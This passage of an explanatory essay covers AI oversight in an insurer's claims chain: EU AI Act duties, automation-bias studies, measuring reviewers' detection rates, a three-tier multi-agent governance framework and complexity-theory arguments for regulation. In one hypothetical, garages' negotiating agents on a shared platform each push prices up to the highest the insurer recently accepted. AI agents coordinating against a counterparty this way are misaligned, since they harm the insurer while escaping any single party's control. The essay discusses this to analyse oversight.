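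The second argument is a convincing reason to move some duties to the suppliers, but not all of them. Most of the checks described so far, including paired tests, random audits and recalibration, need only a system's inputs, outputs and correct outcomes. The assembler's main needs from a supplier are advance notice of changes, time to compare the old and new versions, and a list of known failures. The supplier could provide all of these without revealing the model's weights. It could also run a probe itself and send a confidence score with each answer.

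The assembler should remain responsible for testing the whole chain, and the insurer for checking the results on its own customers. The amended Article 25 divides the work roughly this way, but it relies on contracts, and a small insurer may have little bargaining power with a large AI developer.

### Can a human reviewer catch the mistake?

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The article sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer has to catch.

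Knowing about the bias may not be enough to avoid it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The table shows the percentage of X-rays for which the radiologists chose the right category.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
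|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Extensive | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

Explanations don't reliably solve the problem. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases with chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and suggestions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

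Reviewers can also overrule correct answers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone. Working together tended to help where people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt where the AI was more accurate. As models improve, a reviewer who often overrides them could therefore make decisions worse.

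In most of these experiments, people received advice from a single system. Reviewing a chain is probably harder, because the reviewer may see only what the components passed on. A handler who receives the claims assistant's description, its estimate and a "passed" verdict has three documents that agree but all depend on what the photo model detected. If the description omits a cracked headlamp, the handler would have to check the photographs to find out.

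Handlers also need time. If a full review takes ten minutes, reviewing all 2,000 weekly claims would take 333 hours, the work of about nine people. Reviewing only the 12% that the checking model normally refers would take 40 hours, but handlers would not see any of the errors that the model misses.

Having handlers write down their own estimate before they see the system's can reduce overreliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the interface made them think first, though they liked these designs least. The insurer can also measure how many errors its reviewers catch by secretly adding claims with known errors to their queue. If handlers catch 30 of 50, their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 74%. Human review can then be a safeguard, but the insurer should rely on the measured rate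 and not assume that reviewers will notice whatever the models missed.

### Agents that deal with other firms' agents

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when systems from different organisations act on each other's messages. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, set out a framework for this in August 2026. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded the work. The framework sorts deployments into three tiers by the rules that all the agents are certain to share. Suppose the insurer had an agent that negotiates repair prices:

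| Tier | Example | What the insurer can do about a harmful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The agent deals only with the insurer's other agents | Change or stop any of them |
| Federated governance | It deals with garages' agents on a platform with common rules | Stop its own agent and ask the platform to enforce the rules |
| Open environment | It deals with any agent that contacts it over the internet | Stop its own agent or refuse to deal with the other |

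With each successive tier, more of the necessary controls are ones the insurer can't apply itself. On the shared platform, for instance, every garage's agent might raise its price to the highest the insurer recently accepted. Prices would climb even though no agent had broken a rule, and the insurer couldn't correct the garages' agents itself. Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk they examine, and where nobody currently can.

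The framework helps an organisation see where its own control ends before it connects an agent to others. But the tiers depend on who governs the agents, and that organisation may not have built the models inside them. An insurer in the first tier has the power to stop all its agents but can still be surprised by a supplier's update. The researchers chose the risks based on current evidence and don't claim the list is complete.

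### The case for governing AI as a complex system

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that AI systems and the settings in which they operate are complex systems, and that regulators should design their rules for this. They compare AI to financial markets and power networks, in which many parts interact and a small fault can spread widely. If many products use the same model, their failures may be connected. They criticise the AI Act for defining systemic risk in terms of "reasonably foreseeable" effects, because the effects of interactions in complex systems are often hard to foresee.

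They recommend that regulators be able to intervene early and on a large scale, adapt rules as evidence arrives, and set risk thresholds suited to systems in which faults can spread. They compare early intervention to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows exactly how dangerous the disease is. They also point out that oversight has to work across a very large number of firms and settings. Manual review may be ineffective on that scale, so automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks.

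The argument is stronger for a supplier whose photo model serves 20 insurers than for a single claims assistant, which has few components and a fixed order. If an update raised serious errors from 5% to 8% at all 20 insurers, one that audits 100 claims a week would need about four weeks to detect the rise with the gambler's test. If the insurers pooled their audits, they could detect it within about two days, because they would have 2,000 a week. Nobody in the chain has a duty to organise this, so a regulator, an industry body or the supplier would have to do it.

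Acting early also has drawbacks that the pandemic comparison can hide. A regulator that suspended the photo model after a false alarm would stop 20 insurers from processing claims normally. The EU amended the AI Act within two years of its entry into force, although Kolt and colleagues had expected it to be difficult to amend. It did so mainly because the standards were late, not because it had learned something new about how AI systems fail.
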